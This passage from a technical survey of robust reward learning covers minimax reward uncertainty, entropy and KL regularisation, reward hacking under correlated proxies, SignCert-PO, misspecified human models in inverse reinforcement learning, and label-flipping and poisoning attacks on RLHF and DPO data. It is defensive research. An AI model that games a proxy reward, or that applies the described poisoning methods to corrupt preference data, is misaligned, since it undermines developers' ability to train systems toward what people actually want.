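The feedback itself usually leaves a set of rewards with a different shape, the feasible set $\mathcal R$. Lazzati and Metelli describe the intended use of the reward by a loss $L(r,x)$, the harm from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The choice $x$ can be a policy, a number or a reward. Their robust choice and its worst-case loss are

$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x),\qquad \mathcal I=\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x).$$

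They call $\mathcal I$ the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If $\mathcal I$ exceeds the loss the developer can accept, no choice is safe and the learner needs more feedback.

In the room where a cabinet blocks the tiles, crossing the rug returns 9 minus the rug penalty, and staying at the door returns 0. If the feasible penalties run from 0.9 to 30, the regret of crossing could be as high as 21, and that of staying as high as 8.1. A robot that chooses once at random, crossing with probability 0.28, has an expected regret of at most 5.8 whatever the penalty is. No policy can guarantee less, so the uninformativeness is 5.8.

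When the reward is known, some optimal policy is always deterministic, but hedging between possible rewards can require a randomized one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that part of the decision then depends on a random-number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare.

One more answer from the owner could settle whether the robot should cross the rug. If the owner would rather have the robot cross than stay uncharged, the penalty is at most 9. Crossing is then optimal for every remaining reward, and the uninformativeness drops to zero, although the penalty could still be anything from 0.9 to 9.

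No single algorithm can solve this minimax problem for every kind of feedback and every use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much more return one given policy earns than another. It accepts demonstrations with a known bound on how suboptimal the demonstrator is, and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies. It solves two convex problems to find the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$ that any feasible reward allows. The robust estimate is the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, with a worst-case error of $(M-m)/2$.

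With probability at least $1-\delta$, finite data add at most $\varepsilon$ to this error. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of recorded trajectories that suffices for each policy is

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

Each environment with demonstrations also needs exploration episodes, whose number follows the same formula with $S+\log(1/\delta)$ in place of the logarithm. The theorem assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback by a margin of at least $\xi$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $\varepsilon=\xi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formulas give 120 million trajectories per policy and 4 billion exploration episodes per environment. A demonstrator's shortfall can't be negative, so $\xi$ can't exceed the shortfall that the learner allows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a demonstrator whom the learner assumes to be exactly optimal.

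Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated road where a person, Alice, values three kinds of object. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could still be anywhere from $-0.62$ to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated it as 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary feasible reward could have led to an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

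### Regularisation as insurance

Developers often add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to encourage exploration or keep training stable. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that such regularisers also protect against changes in the reward. Multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so that occupancies sum to 1, and let $U$ be the policy that picks actions uniformly. An entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ is, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards $U$, and

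$$\max_\pi\Big[J(\pi;r)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)\Big]=\min_{r'}\Big[\max_\pi J(\pi;r')+\alpha\max_s\Big(\frac1{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a e^{(r(s,a)-r'(s,a))/\alpha}-1\Big)\Big].$$

The right side describes an adversary who replaces the reward $r$ with $r'$ and incurs a penalty for the change. The proof rewrites the convex penalty as a maximum of linear functions of the occupancy measure. Subtracting one of these functions is the same as changing the reward, so the regularised problem becomes a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards. A minimax theorem then justifies swapping the maximum and minimum. The regularised policy is also optimal for the adversary's final choice of $r'$.

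Adding a suitable constant to $r'$ makes the penalty zero without making the adversary worse off. Entropy-regularised training therefore maximises the worst-case return over all rewards $r'$ for which the average of $e^{(r-r')/\alpha}$ over the actions is at most 1 in every state. Under this constraint, the adversary can lower the reward of one action only by raising that of another.

The choice at the door can be treated as a single step, with the tiles worth 8.1 and the rug worth 6. With $\alpha=1$, the regularised robot takes the tiles 89% of the time. The adversary lowers the value of the tiles by 0.58 and raises that of the rug by 1.52, so both are worth 7.52. The robot is therefore guaranteed a return of 7.52, which is 0.11 more than the 7.41 guaranteed by always taking the tiles. If the original values are right, it earns 7.87 on average, which is 0.23 less than the 8.1 it would earn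 by always taking the tiles.

The useful part of the theorem is the guaranteed return. Being optimal for the adversary's reward means little by itself, because once both routes are worth 7.52, every policy is optimal, including always taking the rug. Husain and colleagues show that, under a condition that entropy regularisation meets, the worst-case reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$. This is potential shaping of a zero reward, so all policies have equal returns under it.

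That guarantee covers only limited changes in reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ towards a reference policy $\pi_0$, it covers a fall in an action's reward of at most $\alpha\log(1/\pi_0(a))$. In the earlier language model example, bad outputs had probability 0.001 and a learned reward 2 too high. At an optimisation pressure of 10, the KL weight is 0.1, so the guarantee covers a fall of at most 0.69 in their reward. It therefore doesn't cover the true reward, and 96% of the trained model's outputs were bad. The guarantee can cover a fall of 2 only if the pressure is below about 3.5, where at most 3% of outputs would be bad.

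Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let the amount of caution depend on the evidence about each response. They start from a distribution over its reward, such as the scores of several separately trained reward models. An adversary may change this distribution at a KL price of weight $\tau$, which replaces the score by

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

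The formula gives the average score when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is very small. For a Gaussian distribution, it is exactly the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance.

Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at $-1$. The average is 0.6, and the cautious score is 0.18 at $\tau=1$ and $-0.84$ at $\tau=0.1$. For the same values of $\tau$, the Gaussian formula gives 0.24 and $-2.96$, and the second value is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as a default, because small ensembles contain too little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Neither formula adds any caution when all ten models make the same error.

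### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Even when nobody can list the plausible rewards, a developer may believe that the proxy is right on average about ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) formalises this belief as a correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Its remedy, ORPO, penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence between the learned and reference policies' occupancy measures, instead of the usual KL divergence between their action probabilities.

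Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the worst-case return over every reward with correlation $\rho$. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1. After shifting and scaling the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, let $P_\pi$ be the policy's average proxy reward. The worst case then has a closed form, and training solves

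$$\max_\pi\ \rho P_\pi-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-P_\pi^2}.$$

The geometry is the same as in Karwowski and colleagues' penalty, with $\rho=\cos\theta$, except that distances here weight each state and action according to how often the reference policy visits it. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the squared distance from the reference policy, and $P_\pi$ is the part of that distance in the proxy's direction. The second root is therefore the perpendicular part, along which the adversary can turn the reward against the policy. ORPO penalises the whole distance, including the part in the proxy's direction.

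If the true reward has correlation $\rho$ and the policy never does anything that the reference policy doesn't, the objective is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. In the triangle, with the centre as the reference policy, $\rho$ is 0.88. In the original units, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.26 at the edge and 0.07 at the rug corner. These equal the actual improvements because the true reward happens to be the worst one in the set.

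The correlation places no limit on the reward for states and actions the reference policy never visits, so the worst case is unbounded. The program also has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does, which it does by training a classifier to tell the two policies' data apart. Liu and colleagues' bound on the error of this estimate has two terms. The first is of order $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The second doesn't shrink with $n$.

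The experiments covered simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, plus RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. Max-min training achieved a higher true return than the reference policy in all five tasks. It beat ORPO only on the pandemic and insulin tasks, though ORPO's penalty was tuned on the true reward, which a developer can't do in practice. A variant restricted to rewards that are linear in known features did better than the general method on both tasks where it was tried. In the pandemic task its true return was $-9.90$, compared with $-11.01$ for the general method and $-12.01$ for the reference policy.

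Worst-case scores improved far more. In the traffic task with $\rho=0.3$, the score was $-268$ for max-min training and about $-51{,}000$ for ORPO with a matching penalty. But the reference policy scores 0 under this objective, so a perfect optimiser would never return a policy with a negative score. The scores were negative at every tested $\rho$ in all four simulated control tasks. Either training stopped far from the best policy or the estimated visit ratios were badly wrong. The theorem does not guarantee improvement in either case, although true return did improve in the experiments.

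### Updates that a small change could reverse

Some methods apply caution to individual training updates. In a common form of RLHF, the program samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If an advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the model the wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign.

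The last layer computes a reward $w^\top h_j+b$ from the features $h_j$ of response $j$. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector, the advantage is $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. Moving the weights $w$ by a distance $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $\epsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so the smallest move that can flip the sign is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst-case value over all moves of up to $\epsilon$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their distances from the average features are 1 and 10. With $\epsilon=0.1$, their weights are 0.8 and $-1$, so the first update shrinks slightly and the second changes direction.

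Ono and colleagues show that a single worst-case reward for all responses adds the same correction to the policy update, whether or not a particular response's sign is reliable. Their own approach instead allows a different worst-case reward for each response. This is more pessimistic, because a single reward model may not be wrong in all these ways at once.

The certificate covers only small changes to the last layer. It doesn't bound the regret, and it doesn't show that the true reward is within $\epsilon$ of the learned one, or even that it is a linear function of the same features. In practice, the program sets $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch falls below $\epsilon$. With a share of 40%, a setting used in the tests, the program reverses 40% of the updates no matter how accurate the reward model is.

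The experiments used a separate, stronger model to judge true quality. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to a human-written one. The fourth column gives the best result among three other methods against reward hacking.

| Task and model | Before RLHF | Ordinary updates | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
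| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO won in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as ordinary training. Its advantage was largest when the reward model had little preference data. It still needs a KL penalty, because true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the judge's win rate, so a developer without such a judge might choose worse settings.

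### How much caution is too much

The guarantee fails if the set of candidate rewards is too small to include the true one, but too large a set can make every useful policy look dangerous. In the blocked room, a robot that maximises its worst-case return will stay at the door forever, because crossing could return $-21$.

Minimising worst-case regret is less extreme because it also counts missed opportunities. Under this criterion, the robot crossed 28% of the time. With the true penalty of 3, that policy still has a regret of 4.3, while always crossing has none. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies a regret criterion to RLHF.

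Liu and colleagues' results show how much the size of the set can matter. The table gives the true return after max-min training with different values of $\rho$, where a low $\rho$ means little trust in the proxy.

| Task | Reference policy | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.4$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 0.13 | 7.68 | 8.24 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
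| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −750 | −733 | −1,399 | −1,337 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −18.48 | −19.27 | −19.21 | −11.01 | −11.05 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −118.3 | −113.5 | −51.7 | −48.2 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low $\rho$ to excessive caution, but caution alone can't explain them. An exact solution for a $\rho$ below the true correlation would be at least as good as the reference policy, so the large losses at $\rho=0.1$ suggest that the optimisation also becomes unreliable there.

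They recommend starting with a moderate $\rho$ if nothing is known about it, but 0.3 and 0.4 were among the worst settings for the pandemic task. A developer who can obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour can estimate $\rho$ instead. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.4, the standard 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.55. This would be accurate enough for tomato watering, where every tested value from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the reference policy, but not for the traffic task, where only 0.3 and 0.4 did. Narrowing the interval to within 0.05 of the estimate would take about 1,100 samples, which the developer could also use to improve the reward.

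## When the model of the human is wrong

More data can make a reward estimate more precise but can't correct a wrong model of human behaviour. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people follow some other rule, the estimate can still converge, but to the reward that best fits their behaviour under the assumed model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward may not be the person's own.

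Suppose the owner in the room with the rug steers the robot by remote control and plans only two moves ahead. The tile route takes three moves, so it seems to earn nothing, while the rug route earns 6. A Boltzmann-rational owner with $\beta=1$ and this short horizon crosses the rug 99.75% of the time. The learner's model of the owner uses the same $\beta$ but a full horizon, so a rug penalty of $p$ gives log-odds of $(9-p)-8.1=0.9-p$ in favour of the rug. The observed log-odds are 6, so the learner infers $p=-5.1$, a bonus of 5.1 where the true penalty is 3. After a million demonstrations, the 95% confidence interval is $-5.1\pm0.04$. The robot then crosses the rug every time, for a regret of 2.1.

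### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely when a wrong model does no harm. Let $f$ be the learner's model and $g$ the rule that the person actually follows, both of which turn a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and returns some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if

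1. whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent;
2. whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right;
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce;
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way. Under either definition, a model $f$ that meets the second condition is robust to $g$ exactly when $g$ is the same as replacing the person's reward with an equivalent one and then applying $f$. The short-sighted owner fails this test because their behaviour matches that of a far-sighted person who enjoys the rug.

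| Learner's model | Deviations that leave the optimal policies right | Deviations that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action a positive probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any rule whose policy is the entropy-maximising one for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

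The optimality model tolerates no misspecification because it makes the same predictions for any two rewards with the same optimal actions. If the owner crosses the rug even once by mistake, a learner that treats every observed action as optimal must conclude that the two routes are equally good and the penalty is exactly 0.9.

The Boltzmann model is more robust. Suppose the owner picks a route at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the best one, and so takes the tiles 95% of the time. The learner infers a penalty of 3.84 instead of 3, and the robot still takes the tiles. But the owner would behave identically if the penalty were 30, and the learner would again infer 3.84. The learner's error therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the inferred penalty can be far from the true one.

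A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward if the learner is free to fit both the dock's reward and the rug's. If the owner has $\beta=5$ and the learner assumes 1, the learner can explain the behaviour by assigning 50 to the dock and $-15$ to the rug, which leaves the ranking of the robot's options unchanged. A learner who had fixed the dock's reward at 10 would raise the rug penalty to 11.4. Its robot would still take the tiles, but it would not cross the rug if a cabinet blocked the tiles.

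Confusing the two noisy models can make the robot take the wrong route. If there are twelve equally good ways from the rug to the dock, the entropy bonus adds $0.9\times\log12\approx2.24$ to the rug route. This is more than the tiles' lead of 2.1, so a maximum-causal-entropy expert crosses the rug 53% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model leaves out the bonus, infers a penalty of 0.76 and sends the robot over the rug.

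### A wrong discount factor or transition model

Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, a model with the wrong discount factor fails even the weaker standard. This result applies to every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three in the table.

The proof uses shaping to build a counterexample. Suppose the owner discounts at 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.9. A second owner, with the same discount factor as the first, gets 95 more reward for stepping onto the rug and 100 less for going from the rug to the dock. At 0.95 these changes cancel, since $0.95\times100=95$, so both owners behave the same way and the learner infers the same reward for both. But for a planner that discounts at 0.9, the changes add $95-90=5$ to the rug route, which is more than the tiles' lead. The two owners' rewards therefore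 call for different routes at 0.9, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. Judging the result by the owner's discount factor doesn't help, because the learner's data fit many rewards that differ by shaping at 0.9, and these rank policies differently at 0.95.

Redistribution over next states causes the same problem when the transition probabilities are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the command "right" moves the robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give $-1$ for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. With the signs reversed for leftward moves, both average 1 for the command "right", $-1$ for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so they produce the same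 behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an almost correct discount factor or transition model does not guarantee an almost correct ranking of policies. In 2022 they had expected that it would. The proof uses the STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor or transition model, no bound below 0.5 holds for every reward, and 0.5 is about the distance between almost any two rewards.

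This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and the rewards that cause it can be extreme. If the two discount factors differ by only 0.001, shifting the routes by 5 requires changing rewards by about 5,000, while the dock is worth only 10.

### Small errors in the observed policy

The 2024 paper also covers the case where the person's policy is always within a small distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction. The inferred reward is then guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if any two rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model has this property for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as is true of the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

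Continuity causes trouble when two almost identical rewards rank policies in opposite orders, as rewards of 0.01 and $-0.01$ for staying at the dock do. A Boltzmann-rational robot with $\beta=1$ stays at the dock 50.5% of the time under the first and 49.8% under the second. A person who deviates from the model by less than one percentage point could therefore lead the learner to infer the opposite preference.

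The theorem still holds if we exclude such tiny rewards by requiring every candidate to have a certain overall size, because shaping alone can make a reward large. Adding the same large shaping terms to both rewards doesn't change the behaviour or strengthen the faint preference between policies. To avoid the problem, a learner would need to know that the person is far from indifferent between policies, which is a stronger assumption.

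### When the error stays proportional

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they first prove that for any dataset with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, a kind of deviation they consider unlikely in practice.

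Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, must curve downwards at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\ \le\ \frac2c\ \mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{person}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}})\big],$$

where the right side averages over the states that the person visits.

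Suppose the owner discounts at 0.8 but the learner assumes 0.9, and the only unknown is the rug penalty, which lies between 0 and 5. The owner's gap between the routes is 1.4 instead of 2.1, so the learner infers a penalty of 2.3. The divergence at the door is 0.034 and $c$ is 0.016, so the theorem limits the error to about 2. The actual error is 0.7, and the robot still takes the tiles. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence using the difference in discount factors, but with two actions and rewards up to 10, that formula gives a bound of 200.

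This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because log-concavity rules out their counterexamples. Shaping changes the reward without changing any action's probability, so the curve is flat in that direction and $c$ would be zero. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is opaque and that a unique best-fitting reward is rare. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where log-concavity fails. Their bound also leaves out sampling error, because they define the true parameters as those the correct model would fit to the same data.

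### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a network to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the learner's model of the human moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human play. The only unknown was the pad's position, so the experiment gives little evidence about rewards with many parameters.

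*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. When the learner wrongly assumed these people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength often gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

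A human's bias can even help the learner infer the reward, if the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the 1.386 it would get by guessing uniformly among them. For a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because that driver went off the road to overtake only when the reward gave speed enough weight.

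There are also competing models of how people compare clips. Christiano and colleagues' model adds up the reward within each clip, while the regret model measures how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. If one clip ends beside the dock and another in a far corner, and neither has earned any reward yet, the first model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, while the second predicts a clear preference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests experimentally whether people can learn to answer according to a chosen model. It also compares their answers with versions of the models without Boltzmann noise, since the shape of the noise is another assumption.

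*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce their choice probabilities exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. If annotators skim that last pair and A wins by only 0.5, no reward fits exactly. A developer can check this condition from the data, but data that pass can still reflect the annotators' biases. Suppose annotators register only 0.3 of a true advantage of 1, and their habit of choosing shorter answers is worth 0.5. The longer, better answer then loses by 0.2, and a reward can fit the data exactly while encoding the habit.

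### Repairs and what they assume

Restricting the rewards the learner considers can make a wrong model of the human less harmful. When only the rug penalty was unknown, the wrong discount factor did little harm. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward that is non-zero for only one transition. The discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal, so a wrong one is harmless. But the true reward must belong to the restricted class, and large errors about behaviour can still mislead the learner, as the two-move planner did when only one number was unknown.

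Another option is to learn the person's biases along with the reward. Crossing the rug 99.75% of the time is equally consistent with a short-sighted owner with a penalty of 3 and a far-sighted owner with a bonus of 5.1, so the data alone can't separate them. In a 2018 impossibility result reviewed by Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest joint explanation still allows degenerate solutions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds a similar ambiguity between reward, attention and habit. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes the smaller adjustment of lowering $\beta$ for comparisons that a bias has probably affected, so that they count for less. This requires some way to recognise those comparisons.

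Some biases fade as the person learns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, first assume only that the person's average regret tends to zero. In a task with one state, an observer who always predicts that the person's latest action is best then has a total loss of at most 1 plus the person's regret. But as with an optimal expert, no method can guarantee learning the sizes of the rewards. If the person instead makes Boltzmann choices from estimates that converge to the truth, an observer can recover the rewards from the frequencies of the actions if $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards are known.

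Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, which helps if the different kinds have different errors. The two-move planner might still judge finished clips correctly and prefer the tiles 95% of the time, which implies a penalty of 3. The conflict with the penalty of $-5.1$ inferred from the demonstrations would show that one of the models is wrong. Pooling the data would hide this conflict. With equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, the best joint fit is a penalty of 0.36, and the robot crosses the rug.

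Another approach avoids a noise model and assumes only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is then nearly optimal under every reward consistent with these limits, as long as the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally. They construct datasets where the bound on suboptimality is arbitrarily close to zero, while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error. The guarantee still depends on the limits being correct.

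Villin and colleagues keep the maximum-causal-entropy model but assume that the expert acts on a slightly wrong reward, which is the same in every environment. Up to constant factors, the learned policy's regret is at most the usual estimation error plus $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, the expert's worst shortfall. More demonstrations reduce only the estimation error. If only the noise level is wrong, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error raises regret by up to four times as much as a 10% error.

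This theorem applies only if the wrong reward is very close to the right one. With ten steps, features of length at most 1 and a noise parameter of 1, the two sets of reward weights can differ by at most $1/110$ in the directions that the demonstrations can reveal. A 10% error in the noise level meets this condition only if the weights have a length of at most 0.09 in those directions. The two-move planner is far from meeting it, because its apparent rug penalty differs from the true one by 8.1.

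## Corrupted and adversarial feedback

A learner with the right model of its owner can still learn the wrong reward function if some of the labels in its data are not the owner's real answers. Guarantees against this depend on what corrupts the data and how much it can change.

| Threat | What changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Each label may flip by chance | A flip probability |
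| Contamination | An attacker reads the whole dataset, then rewrites some comparisons | A share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset |
| Flip budget | An attacker watches a learner collect labels and flips some as they arrive | A total of $C$ flips |
| Preference shift | Users bring different prompts or tastes from those in the training data | A distance $\rho$ between the two distributions |
| Perturbed observations | A robot's sensors misreport its surroundings while it works | The total size of the errors |

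A preference shift can occur even if every label is honest, and perturbed observations don't affect the training data at all.

### Random flips and chosen flips

A learner can correct for random label flips if their rate is known and it has enough comparisons. Suppose the owner prefers the tiles to the rug in 95.3% of comparisons, which implies a rug penalty of 3, but a faulty button randomly flips a quarter of the labels. The recorded labels then favor the tiles 72.6% of the time, and a learner that doesn't correct for the flips infers a penalty of 0.98. If the flip rate is known, the learner can subtract 0.25 from 0.726 and divide by 0.5 to recover the 95.3%, though it needs about 18 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

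Some systems deliberately flip labels at a known rate so that no single label reveals what a person answered. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study this privacy method together with attacks. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, they prove that the loss with random flips shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for clean data. An earlier bound shrank only as $n^{-1/4}$.

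They also prove that an attack does more harm after the privacy step than before it. Suppose the privacy step flips a quarter of the labels and an attacker then changes 1% of them. The learner divides by 0.5 to correct for the flips, which doubles the attack's effect to two percentage points. If the attack comes first, the flips halve its effect and the division restores it to one percentage point.

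An attacker who chooses which labels to flip may need very few. Flipping about 24% of the rug-versus-tiles labels makes the robot cross the rug, so if only 20 of a million logged comparisons are of that kind, five flips are enough.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the loss of learners that observe numerical rewards. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, some state-action pair accounts for at most $1/(SA)$ of the data. An attacker who changes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records, all from that pair, can shift its average reward by $SA\varepsilon$. Suppose the pair appears better than another action by half that amount. The learner can't tell whether the pair really is better, or is worse and has corrupted records. In one of these cases it will lose at least $SAH\varepsilon/2$ over $H$ steps, however much data it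 has. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, changing one record in 10,000 can reduce the return by 0.2 out of a possible 10.

For $d$ linear features, the limit is of order $dH\varepsilon$. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a similar limit of order $d\zeta/n$ when the total corruption of $n$ records is at most $\zeta$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$ without full coverage, so the learner needs the corruption level as an input.

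*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) bounds how many false comparisons it takes for an attacker to make DPO learn a target policy. Its results suggest that when that target is far from the reference policy, DPO stays closer to the reference policy under attack than RLHF does.

### Fitting the most plausible comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker has altered a share $\varepsilon$ of a dataset of trajectory comparisons. The attacker may change the labels, the recorded trajectories or both. Rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. The full method has four steps:

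1. Filter the features. The program estimates how feature differences normally vary, using a method that tolerates outliers, and removes comparisons with extreme features. Otherwise a few invented trajectories could outweigh thousands of honest ones.
2. Fit the reward to the most likely $1-\varepsilon$ share of the remaining comparisons.
3. Build a confidence set of rewards that explain the data almost as well.
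4. Find the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference policy, using a planner that also tolerates corrupted data.

The second step is called trimmed maximum likelihood:

$$\hat\theta\in\arg\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $S$ is the set of comparisons to keep. Finding the best combination of $\theta$ and $S$ is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that best fit the current reward and refitting the reward to them. It stops when the likelihood improves by less than $\varepsilon^2$. Mandal and colleagues prove that this reaches an approximately stationary point, which is sufficient for their bounds.

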